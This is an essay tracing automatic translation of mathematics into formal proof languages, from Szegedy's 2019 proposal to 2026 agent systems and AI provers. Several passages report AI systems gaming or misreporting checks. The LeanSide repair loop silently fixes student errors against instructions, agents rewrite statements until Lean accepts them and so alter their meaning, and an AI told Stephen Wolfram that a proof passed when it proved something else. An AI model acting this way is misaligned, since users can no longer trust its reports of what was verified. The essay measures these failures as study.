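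Szegedy's argument depended most on a premise he barely defended, that a machine would have to learn to reason from formal data. There was a good reason for the premise, because a kernel can automatically reward a correct formal proof, while an informal proof needs an expert reader. But a language model might instead learn to reason directly from informal proofs, which would make the abundance of text an advantage rather than an obstacle. Machines could then become strong mathematicians before they could translate, and people would need translation mainly to check what the machines had proved. Szegedy's slides came close to this idea when they recommended training large models on all available mathematics, formal and informal. His diagram of the system, however, separated the language model from the formal reasoning agent, and only the agent worked with the proof assistant.

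## The learning system proposed in 2019

Szegedy outlined his system in only about four pages of the 2019 draft. Before the outline, he described a simpler design that translates sentences directly into formulas, and explained why he expected it to fail. The translator in his proposed system does not output formulas.

### Direct translation and its failure modes

The simpler design works much like the 2017 program of Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil. A translator proposes several formal versions of a statement, and a prover tries to prove or refute each one. When the prover finds a version that is true but not trivial, the translator trains on it.

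The prover gives the translator feedback to learn from. Szegedy compared the task with writing programs from descriptions in English. A program that does what its description asks shows only that the translator could already handle that description, and the description alone doesn't reveal when a program is wrong, so the translator cannot improve without a large supply of correct programs. Mathematics partly avoids this problem because a bad translation of a true theorem is often false, and a prover can sometimes discover that without human help.

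Szegedy saw four ways in which such a system could still fail:

- The first translator is too weak to start the loop. It produces so few correct translations that it never gets better.
- Errors feed on themselves. If the test for accepting a translation is too lenient, mistranslations enter the training data and the translator learns to make more of them.
- The system stalls. The translator produces many incorrect statements that the prover can never verify, and improvement slows to a stop.
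- The system cannot cross between fields. It formalizes much of one field, but the next is so different that its translations there never succeed.

He objected to direct translation mainly because papers rely on definitions given elsewhere. To translate a sentence correctly, a system might have to find the right textbook, compare its definitions with those in the formal library, and write new ones wherever they differ. Kevin Buzzard was blunter about the difficulty in *autoformalization?*, a discussion that duck_master opened in 2021 on the Lean users' chat server. He wrote that experts leave gaps in their papers without indicating whether filling them takes a trivial calculation or a standard theorem with a highly complex proof. He called it "a complete joke" to think that computers were anywhere near understanding modern research papers in his field.

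### Points instead of formulas

Szegedy proposed to combine exploration with what he called approximate translation. As in premise selection, a neural network turns each statement into an embedding, a list of n numbers that can be pictured as a point in n-dimensional space. A well-trained network places similar statements close together. Szegedy's translator only has to estimate the point where the correct formula should lie. A separate search then looks for a proved theorem near that point.

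The system has three neural networks, which train together.

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| e, the formal embedding model | A formal statement | The statement's point |
| a, the approximate translation model | A picture of an informal statement | The point that e would give to its correct formal version |
| g, the exploration guidance model | A proved theorem, a target point and the point of a second theorem | A probability for each kind of inference step, and a score for using the second theorem in it |

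In Szegedy's notation, S is the set of grammatically correct formal statements, and S′ is the set of those that have a formal proof. A picture of k by l pixels is an element of ℝ^(k×l), so the first two models are functions e: S → ℝⁿ and a: ℝ^(k×l) → ℝⁿ. If t(p) is the correct formalization of the picture p, training should bring a(p) as close as possible to e(t(p)). The system does not receive t(p), since that is the formula it is meant to find.

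The inference steps, which Szegedy called conversions, are functions too. Each takes a true statement and a list of other true statements and returns a new true statement, for example by rewriting a theorem with an equation. The search therefore runs from known facts towards a goal, the opposite direction to DeepHOL's. This has a large advantage here, because every statement the search reaches is already a theorem. The system therefore cannot stall on false translations, although it can still fail to reach the right theorem.

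Approximate translation also tolerates some of the vagueness of informal mathematics. For example, a direct translator has to produce one of the two equivalent definitions of a sphere packing, but e should place them near each other, so the output of a can be close to both. Missing conditions might also cause less trouble. In the 2021 discussion, Jason Rute raised the case of identities about natural numbers like (n − m) + m = n, which mathematicians accept but fails in Lean unless n is at least m. A literal translation would be false, and the prover would reject it. A forward search could reach only the version with the condition, which ought to lie close to the target.

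All of this depends on what e treats as similar. Szegedy suggested taking e from a network trained for premise selection. Such a network may put two theorems close together because they help in the same proofs, even if their meanings differ.

### An example: the sum of two even integers

Suppose that a textbook page states that the sum of two even integers is even. In the notation of the Kepler example, a faithful translation is:

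```
!m n. even m /\ even n ==> even (m + n)
```

The system starts with the picture of the sentence and a library of proved theorems. The model a converts the picture into a target point, and the model g then chooses inference steps that should lead towards it. The search might start from the distributive law, which gives 2x + 2y = 2(x + y). The next step applies the definition of an even integer, which is one of the form 2k, to show that 2x + 2y is even. A further step replaces 2x and 2y with any two even integers m and n, which produces the formula above.

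After each step, e computes the new theorem's point and the system measures its distance from the target. Reinforcement learning rewards g for getting close. If the final theorem is close enough and passes the filters, the picture and the formula become a training pair for a, which learns to map the picture to the formula's actual point. The proof records which theorems were useful, and this becomes training data for e. The new theorem joins the library, and the next round starts with better networks. In practice, the search would pursue targets from many pages at once, so a run that misses one target might hit another.

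Several other formulas could lie near the same target.

| Candidate | Status | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| `even m /\ even n ==> even (m + n)` | True, and the right theorem | The system accepts it |
| `even m ==> even (m + n)` | False, for example when m = 2 and n = 1 | A forward search never reaches it |
| `even m /\ even n /\ even (m + n) ==> even (m + n)` | Trivially true, because it assumes its conclusion | A filter rejects it |
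| `even m /\ even n ==> even (m * n)` | True, but about products | A filter may or may not reject it |

To catch the trivial candidate, the system tries to prove it without the facts that the textbook's proof uses, in this case the definition of an even number. A prover can show that a statement implies itself without that definition, so the candidate is almost certainly a mistranslation. The correct formula passes the test because it can't be proved without the definition.

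The candidate about products is more dangerous because it is a real theorem and its proof also needs the definition of an even number. If the system accepts it, the model a learns to associate the word "sum" with multiplication, which makes later targets less accurate.

### Learning from missed targets

At first g would rarely reach a target, so it would rarely earn a useful reward. To deal with this sparse reward, Szegedy proposed hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had introduced for robots in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They explain it with the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. An ordinary learning program would learn only that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so hindsight experience replay lets the program also store it as a successful example of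 how to hit that spot.

They tested the idea on a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The program could flip one bit at a time and had to match a target pattern, but the reward depended only on whether the whole pattern matched. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so a program that flips bits at random will practically never succeed. A standard learning program solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it solved the task up to 50 bits. The technique also made it possible to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects when its only reward was for success.

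Hindsight replay requires a goal that the failed attempt achieved. A forward search always has one, since every run ends at some theorem. Suppose a run aimed at a theorem about the sum of even integers ends at the theorem that an even number times any integer is even. Training can treat that theorem's point as the original target, which gives g a complete, successful example of how to reach it. Szegedy expected this to produce plenty of highly rewarded examples, even from random exploration.

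Later experiments supported him on this point. *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021) describes an automated prover that reuses the formulas generated in failed attempts as additional goals. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, a system that starts from axioms alone and makes up its own conjectures. It could prove only about 10 to 20 percent of its first conjectures, but it also learned from failed attempts. Trying to prove the false conjecture 2 + 1 = 0, for example, may produce a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which Minimo then trains on. Each search could yield hundreds of new true statements. Without training on these statements, the system came to propose only easy conjectures.

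Minimo worked on a very small scale, with proofs of at most 11 steps in logic, arithmetic and group theory. Poesia and colleagues had to discard facts the system had already proved, because it kept rediscovering trivial ones such as 0 = 0. The technique trains *g* to reach a given point, which is only one part of Szegedy's problem. A run that misses its target doesn't show where the sentence on the page belongs. Only accepted matches can train *a* to place it, so the quality of the translator depends on the filters.

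### Filtering the candidates

Szegedy offered several ways to reject bad matches besides the test for trivial truth. The system should discard false candidates. This check matters when a network guesses statements instead of deriving them, and it rarely rejects a correct match as long as most statements in published papers are true. The system should also discard candidates that are very long or repeat the same parts, since people seldom write such theorems. Minimo later produced theorems of this kind. Its hardest conjecture in group theory was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element. The proof took nine steps, but no textbook would contain the theorem.

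Another of his filters uses a prover to check whether a candidate is trivially equivalent to something already in the library. If it is, he thought it unlikely to be interesting. This makes sense for a search that keeps finding the same facts in different forms, but it is a problem early in training, when the translator most needs examples. The library probably already contains the theorem about even integers, so the filter would discard a correct translation of it.

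The last filter translates a candidate back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original sentence. It is the best protection against the theorem about products, which should be translated back as "the product of two even integers is even". However, the check works only if the two translators make different mistakes. If both have learned to confuse sums with products, the wrong formula is translated back into the original sentence.

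Szegedy did not claim to have solved the problem. He called filtering "one of the most critical and weakest" points of his proposal, and the next sentence breaks off after "It will need a lot". The problem outlasted the rest of the design. The Topos Institute (2026) listed four challenges for large-scale autoformalization, and the first was "Is the formalization the same?"

### Where the first translator comes from

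Szegedy also called creating the first translator the weakest point of the plan. The loop can improve a translator, but the translator needs some skill before any of its targets are worth pursuing. He suggested starting with a list of words. The initial formal library would contain fewer than a thousand definitions, and people could match each to its informal names without much effort, linking both "orthogonal" and "perpendicular" to the same formal concept, for example. A statement's first embedding would then be a count of the concepts in it.

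Such counts distinguish sums from products but ignore word order. "If m is even, then m + 2 is even" and "if m + 2 is even, then m is even" map to the same point. Szegedy therefore wanted to add other sources of data. The few hundred matched statements from the Kepler project could serve mainly as a test, and a program could turn formal statements into stilted but readable English.

Szegedy also borrowed cycle-consistency, an idea from work on translating between languages without matched texts. The system trains one translator, T, from informal to formal and another, T′, in the opposite direction, and requires T′(T(x)) to be close to the original x. He recognized that this requirement was not enough, and proposed also checking that a translation contained roughly the concepts on the word list. This check would prevent T from swapping "sum" and "product" and T′ from swapping them back.

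The word list also shows why new fields would be hard. Szegedy hoped that exploration would help, since the basic facts of a field are the easiest to find and could teach the translator the field's vocabulary. But conversions only derive theorems from other theorems, and his outline has no step that introduces a new definition. A search that starts in a library without random variables will therefore not reach a theorem about them, however good its target is. In the discussion opened by duck_master, Rute pointed out that proof assistants lacked even common subjects. He knew of none with extensive probability theory, and he doubted that any AI of the time could match such ideas before people had designed formal versions of them.

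### Three bets on the design

Szegedy made three choices in the draft that later systems could prove right or wrong. He was much more confident about some than others.

Szegedy wanted the system to read pictures of pages because mathematics relies on formulas and diagrams, people work from the same pages, and pictures would save engineers from reconciling different text formats. In his conclusion he stated flatly that a formalization system would be easier to create from images than from text. The drawback was that language models were improving quickly by training on vast amounts of text. To benefit from them, he suggested extracting the words from each picture and training the image network to reproduce a language model's embeddings. He admitted that this would ignore the formulas and graphs, which were his main reason for using images.

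**Points over direct translation.** Szegedy wrote that direct translation would be "brittle, hard to engineer and unlikely to work". Others kept working on it. In December 2019, *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar* (Wang, Brown and colleagues) reported further experiments in translating LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, into Mizar. Szegedy's prediction proved wrong within three years. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues), which he co-authored, reported that language models could directly translate 25.3 percent of a set of competition problems perfectly.

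Szegedy preferred HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle, which use similar versions of higher-order logic. They had large libraries, were easy to extend and followed the classical logic of most textbooks. Coq's definition of the real numbers differs from the usual one, and Mizar had restrictive licensing and was written in Pascal. Lean was gaining users but had no significant library. By 2026 it had one, and *AIProver* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes theorem statements directly in Lean. This does little to weaken Szegedy's proposal, since he had expected the choice of system to have a "negligible effect" and thought that the size of the library mattered most.

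### The shift towards large language models in 2020

By his conference talk in July 2020, Szegedy had changed his priorities. Three of the four ideas he listed for the future came from the draft: cycle-consistency, hindsight replay for guided exploration, and images as input. He put a new idea first, which was to train large models on all available mathematics by having them generate it. In the draft he had discussed training on unlabelled material separately for formal and informal mathematics, among refinements that might or might not be essential.

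The slides suggest why he changed his mind. One table lists the sizes of neural networks, from 60 million parameters for AlexNet in 2012 to 175 billion for GPT-3 and 600 billion for Google's GShard in 2020. Other slides present his group's work with the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2020 that the group had published results that June from its efforts to use natural language processing methods.

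The group's new training task also departed from the draft's reliance on points. In 2019 Szegedy had proposed hiding part of a formula and training a network either to predict the missing part's embedding or to pick the part from a list. He doubted that networks could write true formulas often enough to be useful. In the 2020 version, a transformer receives the incomplete formula and writes the missing part symbol by symbol, as transformers do when translating between languages.

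## Translating mathematics into formal language, 2022 to 2026

Direct translation, which Szegedy had rejected in 2019, began to work with a language model that nobody had trained for the task. By 2026, systems that translate directly had formalized whole textbooks and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### A language model and a few examples

Wu and colleagues tested two models in 2022, and the more successful was Codex, which OpenAI had built to write computer code. The researchers showed it ten competition problems with their formal versions in Isabelle, then asked it to translate a new one. Many competition problems ask for a number, but a formal theorem has to be a statement, so they added the answer to the end of each question. Codex then wrote the Isabelle version directly, without target points or a search.

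One of Codex's successes was formalizing a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad. It concerns functions f that turn every non-negative whole number into a non-negative whole number, and contestants had to show that applying f twice can never amount to adding 1987 to every number. Codex wrote a theorem that assumes such a function exists and concludes "False". It had turned the problem's phrase "there is no function" into a proof by contradiction, and had inferred the type of f from the statement that f maps the set of these numbers "into itself".

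The result surprised the researchers, because Codex's training data could have included very little Isabelle code and almost no informal statements paired with formal ones. The largest archive of Isabelle proofs is 180 megabytes, less than 0.18 percent of that data. Model size seemed to matter more than specialized data. Of three versions of PaLM, a Google language model, only the largest could translate a simple word problem about schoolgirls lining up in rows.

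The researchers checked 150 translations by hand and found 38 perfect. The most common fault, found in 46 translations, was failing to match an informal concept to its formal counterpart. For example, Codex often did not link "the greatest possible value" to Isabelle's function for a maximum. Fifteen problems needed a definition that Isabelle lacked.

Wu and colleagues then used the translations to train a prover. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results were valid Isabelle. The prover found proofs for 782 of these, trained on them, and found 1,011 on its next attempt. Two rounds of this training raised the share of test problems it proved in miniF2F, a set of competition problems that people had formalized, from 29.9 to 35.2 percent. The best earlier result was 29.6 percent.

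Most of the 3,363 statements were probably mistranslations, if the rate in the hand-checked sample held. The prover improved anyway, because a valid proof is useful training data even when the statement it proves is a mistranslation. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind prover, also trained on translated problems. A translation used to check whether someone's theorem is true has to be much more accurate.

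### From a sentence to a checked proof

Wu and colleagues translated statements but not proofs, and thought that formalizing entire theories with their definitions would require new research ideas. The systems of 2026 do this by adding other steps around the translation. They rely mostly on AI agents, language models that can run programs and act on the results.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of this kind for Lean. Their main example is the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The version they use is that if you choose more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner must have √n or more chosen neighbours. For example, any three corners of a square include one that is next to both of the others.

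An agent first drafts the formal statement. Its conclusion is:

```
∃ v ∈ S, n ≤ Hypercube.degreeIn n S v ^ 2
```

Here S is the set of chosen corners, and the long expression counts the neighbours of v in S. The formal version squares the count instead of taking the square root of n, which is equivalent and keeps everything in whole numbers. The agent writes `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

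Lean then compiles the statement, checking its grammar and whether each operation applies to the right kind of object. If compilation fails, an agent can read the error message, rewrite the code and try again.

A second agent then receives the Lean code and its definitions, but not the original text, and describes in ordinary mathematical language what the code asserts. A person compares this description with the source to check that the meaning matches. The agent doesn't see the source because it might then describe what the author meant instead of what the code states. For one statement about a problem of Paul Erdős, the agent noted that the code also covered the case n = 0. Szegedy had proposed the same kind of back-translation as a filter in 2019, but without a person to judge the result.

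The person who starts a project must approve its goal, definitions and main lemmas one at a time, and once the platform publishes them, nobody can change them. Agents can add any number of other lemmas, and no person checks those. A badly stated lemma may be useless, but it cannot change what a proof of the approved goal proves.

An agent splits up the proof by writing a sketch that derives the goal from lemmas. Huang's argument uses a matrix, and the first lemma is that half of the matrix's eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how it stretches space, are √n and the other half are −√n. The second is that if you keep only the rows and columns for a chosen set of more than half of the corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. The third is that some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbours as that eigenvalue. Lean can confirm that these lemmas together imply the theorem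 before anybody has proved them.

Each lemma then becomes a separate task, and an agent can prove the lemma, split it again or refute it. In this project, one agent based a sketch on a lemma that a second agent proved false. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

### Gauss and the human groundwork

Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao led an effort to formalize the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number and bounds the error. In July 2025, after 18 months, they announced that progress had slowed. That September, Math Inc, the company where Szegedy now works, announced that its system Gauss had finished the formalization in three weeks.

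Gauss had a good deal of help from people. In a February 2026 talk at the Topos Institute, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Patrick Shafto called the progress of 2025 amazing, but noted that people had still checked and corrected translations and spelled out the proof by hand. Shafto had reason to be enthusiastic, since he manages the programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that supported Math Inc's work.

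The next two projects concerned sphere packing, Kepler's problem in higher dimensions. Maryna Viazovska had found the densest packing in 8 dimensions, and in 2024 she and a student, Sidharth Hariharan, began to formalize the proof. Gauss completed the formalization in early 2026. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, objects in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) to treating this as a success for AI alone. He points out that Gauss relied on almost two years of planning and preparation by people. He also considers such a formalization close to worthless on its own, since nobody doubted the theorem. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library that others could use.

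According to Math Inc employee Auguste Poiroux in Scientific American, the company gave Gauss only the published paper for the 24-dimensional proof. Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean. This is much closer to what Szegedy meant by translation without help, but Avigad points out that the 24-dimensional proof builds on the 8-dimensional one, so the human groundwork contributed to both.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

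Costs fell quickly. Chen and colleagues compare four projects from the summer of 2026 with an earlier one by Fabian Gloeckle and others, which used a large swarm of agents. The last row shows the largest Lean proof so far.

| Work formalized | Lines of Lean | Days | Agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook on algebraic combinatorics (Gloeckle and others) | 130,000 | 7 | 30,000 | about $100,000 |
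| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 13 | 6 | $400 |
| Textbook on linear optimization | 17,000 | 7 | 4 | $200 |
| Paper on matrix completion | 81,000 | 16 | 9 | $600 |
| The Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 55,000 | 8 | 3 | $400 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 | dozens | six billion output tokens |

The dollar figures are not comparable because the first is for metered use and the next four are for flat monthly subscriptions. Chen and colleagues also warn that they cannot tell how much of the saving came from their platform and how much from better models.

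Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long and relied on a large body of other work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, written by Claude. The company used an internal research model, which it describes as general-purpose and about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1. The Lean proof follows Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument.

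According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally told the agents what to do first. But the agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two human projects, one led by Kevin Buzzard.

In several earlier failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, whose shared graph of statements shows what remains to be proved and which results depend on it. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, takes this as evidence that an agent's working environment matters as much as the model. The group has an interest in that conclusion, and one of its members, Tianyi Peng, is also the Anthropic researcher who started the run. But the failed attempts suggest that organization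 was a serious obstacle.

Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. They caught several false statements, though not always at the first attempt. On the final day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it held, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case.

The platform checks each proof separately, so Anthropic rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single Lean project to check that they fitted together. A comparison tool confirmed that the final theorem was the intended one. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, also accepted the proof. Running this second check was a reasonable precaution, because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, now fixed, that made a bogus short proof of the same theorem appear in Lean as checked.

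In 2021 Buzzard dismissed the idea that computers were close to understanding modern research papers in his field. After reviewing this proof, he called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and a big step towards formalizing the modern literature automatically. His own project has funding until 2029, and its current aim is only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

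But Claude's proof would be a poor substitute for the library that Buzzard's team is building for people to read and extend. About two in five theorem statements in Claude's proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 19 percent of the files needed individual repairs. Anthropic's formalization covers the famous theorems on which Wiles relied only in the special cases used in the proof, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as formalizations of the general results.

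The blog Computational Complexity (2026) wrote that the proof "hardly caused a stir". Its readers had seen bigger news that week, but the muted reaction also shows how ordinary autoformalization had become. The blog pointed out that nobody needed to write Lean code by hand any more.

### Whether the statement is the right one

The translation of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check, because a person can read the formal statement in a few seconds and Mathlib already contained a version to compare it with. Most theorems depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means while the proof checker still accepts the proof.

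Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematics software Mathematica, ran into this problem when, according to 新智元, an AI told him that his proof had passed, but it had proved something other than what he wanted. His *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026) discusses the power and difficulties of formalization.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often such mistakes happen. They had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search for existing definitions and use Lean's error messages. It produced valid code for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 percent as faithful. Human reviewers disagreed with some of the rejections but confirmed that at least 23.8 percent of the statements had become valid Lean with the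 wrong meaning.

The repair step caused part of the trouble. Error messages accounted for most of the agent's improvement in producing valid code, but nearly half of that improvement was translations that failed the test of whether they kept the original meaning. An agent that keeps rewriting a statement until Lean accepts it may change what the statement means.

*LeanSide* (2026) shows how translation can remove errors from a proof, using a system that checks students' work. Suppose a student forgets to transpose a matrix and so multiplies two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean cannot compile that step, so the system's repair loop silently corrects it, despite instructions to preserve the student's mistakes. Experts found that the system had mistranslated 2 percent of the correct steps and 18 percent of the incorrect ones. This would matter a great deal for checking papers, which Szegedy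 expected to be one of the first uses of autoformalization. A corrected proof is still good evidence that a theorem is true, but it can hide that the author's argument was wrong.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools or a second attempt. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, 83 percent of each model's translations passed, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5.2's own under the same conditions. A closer review of the 54 valid translations that the judge had rejected found only four real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 helped to grade its own work in that review, although the researchers had first tested the method against human judgements. The textbook statements are also much easier than those in research papers, which may define several new concepts before stating a theorem.

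A translated statement can be proved and still be a mistranslation. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports on 314 translated statements that a prover had proved. About 74 percent were true and not trivial, but only about 43 percent were faithful to the original, an estimate that relies on one person's reading of 45 examples. Nearly 23 percent stated only that something equals itself. Szegedy's filter for trivial truths would have removed these, but not the many true statements that were irrelevant to the original.

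Some translation errors can be caught without a human reader. If a problem has exactly one answer, a faithful formal version should be provable for that answer and no other. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tests this by trying to prove each statement with different answers. Two different answers were provable for 5.4 percent of the statements, and two AI judges agreed that most of these statements were mistranslations. The test misses any wrong statement with only one provable answer, and it does not apply to theorems with no answer to vary.

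Human reading therefore remains the final check. *M2F* (2026) describes a system for formalizing textbooks in which people compare every theorem with its source, because AI reviewers may make the same mistakes as the AI translator. The people who checked its test textbooks found nothing to correct, which is encouraging for textbooks. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, responded to Szegedy's October essay by announcing plans to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Checking a project on that scale would need either an enormous number of readers or much better automatic tools.

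Faithfulness was the first of the four challenges in Shafto's talk. The second was to fill the gaps in informal proofs. In his example, one theorem needed 39 definitions and lemmas, but the entire paper contained only 19. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof files contain about 533,000 supporting lemmas, shows that agents can now do this on a large scale. The third was to make sure that a proof really proves its theorem, which Anthropic addressed by rebuilding the project and using a second kernel.

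Shafto's fourth challenge was to turn formal proofs back into something people can read. In 2022, Wu and colleagues had found translating out of formal language easier than translating into it, with Codex correctly translating 29 of 38 advanced Isabelle statements into English. Explaining a long proof is much harder, and Anthropic published the Fermat proof with a written guide but no comments in the code. Two researchers in Physics World disagree about what people will gain from such proofs. François Charton hopes that translation in both directions will preserve and extend mathematical knowledge, while David Bessis calls autoformalization, at least as some companies practise it, "AI slop".

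### Which of the 2019 failures occurred

Szegedy had feared that the first translator would be too weak to start the loop, but general language models had learned enough from ordinary text and code to start translating without special training. The word lists and embeddings of the 2019 design turned out to be unnecessary.

His second fear, that errors would compound, came true only in part. Wu and colleagues trained the prover on its proofs of translated statements, but never trained the translator on its own output, so training did not reinforce the translator's mistakes. A related problem appeared in the repair loop, where a system may change a statement's meaning to produce valid code. Errors can also spread within a project, since every proof that relies on a badly stated lemma inherits the mistake. Prove2Me limits the damage by having people approve the most important statements before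 agents start work.

Szegedy also expected that a system might stall trying to prove false statements. False statements did turn up, even on the last day of the Fermat project, but by then agents could refute them and write corrected versions. The earlier Fermat attempts stalled because the agents lost track of their work, not because of false statements.

Moving between fields is still difficult. Poiroux told Scientific American that Gauss could not yet formalize proofs in many areas because Lean lacked the necessary building blocks. The Fermat project shows that agents can create such building blocks. They wrote formal versions of modular curves, Hecke algebras and other advanced concepts that Mathlib lacked, and adapted some others from Buzzard's project. Jason Rute had thought this beyond the AI of 2021. But most of the agents' versions were too specialized for other mathematicians to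 reuse.

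## Formal provers that train on their own proofs

Szegedy expected a prover to improve by practising on translated mathematics. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups built provers that work this way, most of them in Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first to reach the level of an olympiad medallist, and it most resembles his proposal. Later provers proved harder theorems but depended more on language models that had learned mathematics from ordinary text before any formal training.

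### Expert iteration and why it stalls

Most of these systems use some form of expert iteration. It needs a set of formal statements and a prover π, which gives each possible proof y of a statement x a probability π(y | x). One round has four steps:

1. The prover writes k attempted proofs of each statement.
2. Lean's kernel accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. Training makes the accepted proofs more likely, by increasing the sum of log π(y | x) over all accepted pairs.
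4. The retrained prover attempts the statements again.

If the prover proves a statement with probability p in one attempt, it finds at least one proof in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 32 attempts, this is about 97 percent when p is one in ten, about 3 percent when p is one in a thousand, and practically zero when p is one in a million. Statements that are too hard therefore give the prover almost nothing to train on, and it learns little from those that are too easy because it can already prove them. As the prover improves, more statements become too easy, and unless new ones are added, it is left with those it has almost no chance of proving.

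Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, describe a prover that could prove about 11 percent of LeanWorkbook, a collection of some 89,000 problems translated into Lean. It then made 2.5 million attempts at the rest, and only 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000. Dong and Ma also doubt that a prover can learn university-level techniques by practising on school-level problems, however long it trains.

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a remedy, which was to train a prover on problems of varied difficulty without needing anyone to supply the proofs. They argued that this could provide the main benefit of self-play in games, which is keeping the difficulty at the right level without human help. When the problems were varied enough, simple expert iteration solved harder and harder ones.

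### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in Nature in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The system began with about a million problems in ordinary language. An automatic translator turned them into about 80 million formal problems by producing many variations of each, according to Boulay, Moulin and Chai in *Alphaproof and the IMO*. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls learning at this scale the key to AlphaProof's advantage over earlier methods, which learned from fixed collections of human proofs.

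AlphaProof tried to disprove statements half the time, and it stopped training on any it refuted. False mistranslations therefore did little harm, and AlphaProof avoided the stalling that Szegedy had feared.

The prover had only 3 billion parameters. It first trained on a general dataset of 300 billion tokens (fragments of words and symbols). It then learned to imitate 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, each pairing the state of a proof with the tactic a person had used. After that, it learned mainly from its own proofs, and human steps made up only 10 percent of the data during the main phase of reinforcement learning.

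AlphaProof searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searched for moves. From each state of a proof, the network suggested several tactics and estimated how promising the resulting states were. Each step subtracted one point from the score, so a three-step proof scored −3 and a ten-step proof scored −10. The reward therefore favoured short proofs as well as correct ones.

A separate program chose the problems AlphaProof practised on. It gave a weight of 1 to problems it classed as interesting, 0.1 to undecided ones, 0.001 to those AlphaProof had fully proved and 0 to those it had disproved. A problem started with 250 steps of search, and each failure raised this by 17 percent, up to a limit of 16,000, which took 27 failures to reach. This let the program keep returning to a hard problem without searching for long at the start.

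For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test. It generated many variants of each problem, then ran the same reinforcement learning loop on only that problem and its variants. Jason Rute (2024), citing an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, wrote that the system might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the last and hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Together they were the first AI systems to reach silver-medal standard. But they took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

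People also translated all of AlphaProof's questions into Lean by hand. For the four that asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it, a general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote hundreds of candidate answers, so the formal prover didn't have to come up with its own. The candidates included the correct answer every time, according to a passage from the Nature paper quoted in Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*.

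Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on a larger set of past olympiad problems. The table shows the share it proved in each subject. A TPU-day is one day of computing on a TPU, one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
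| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

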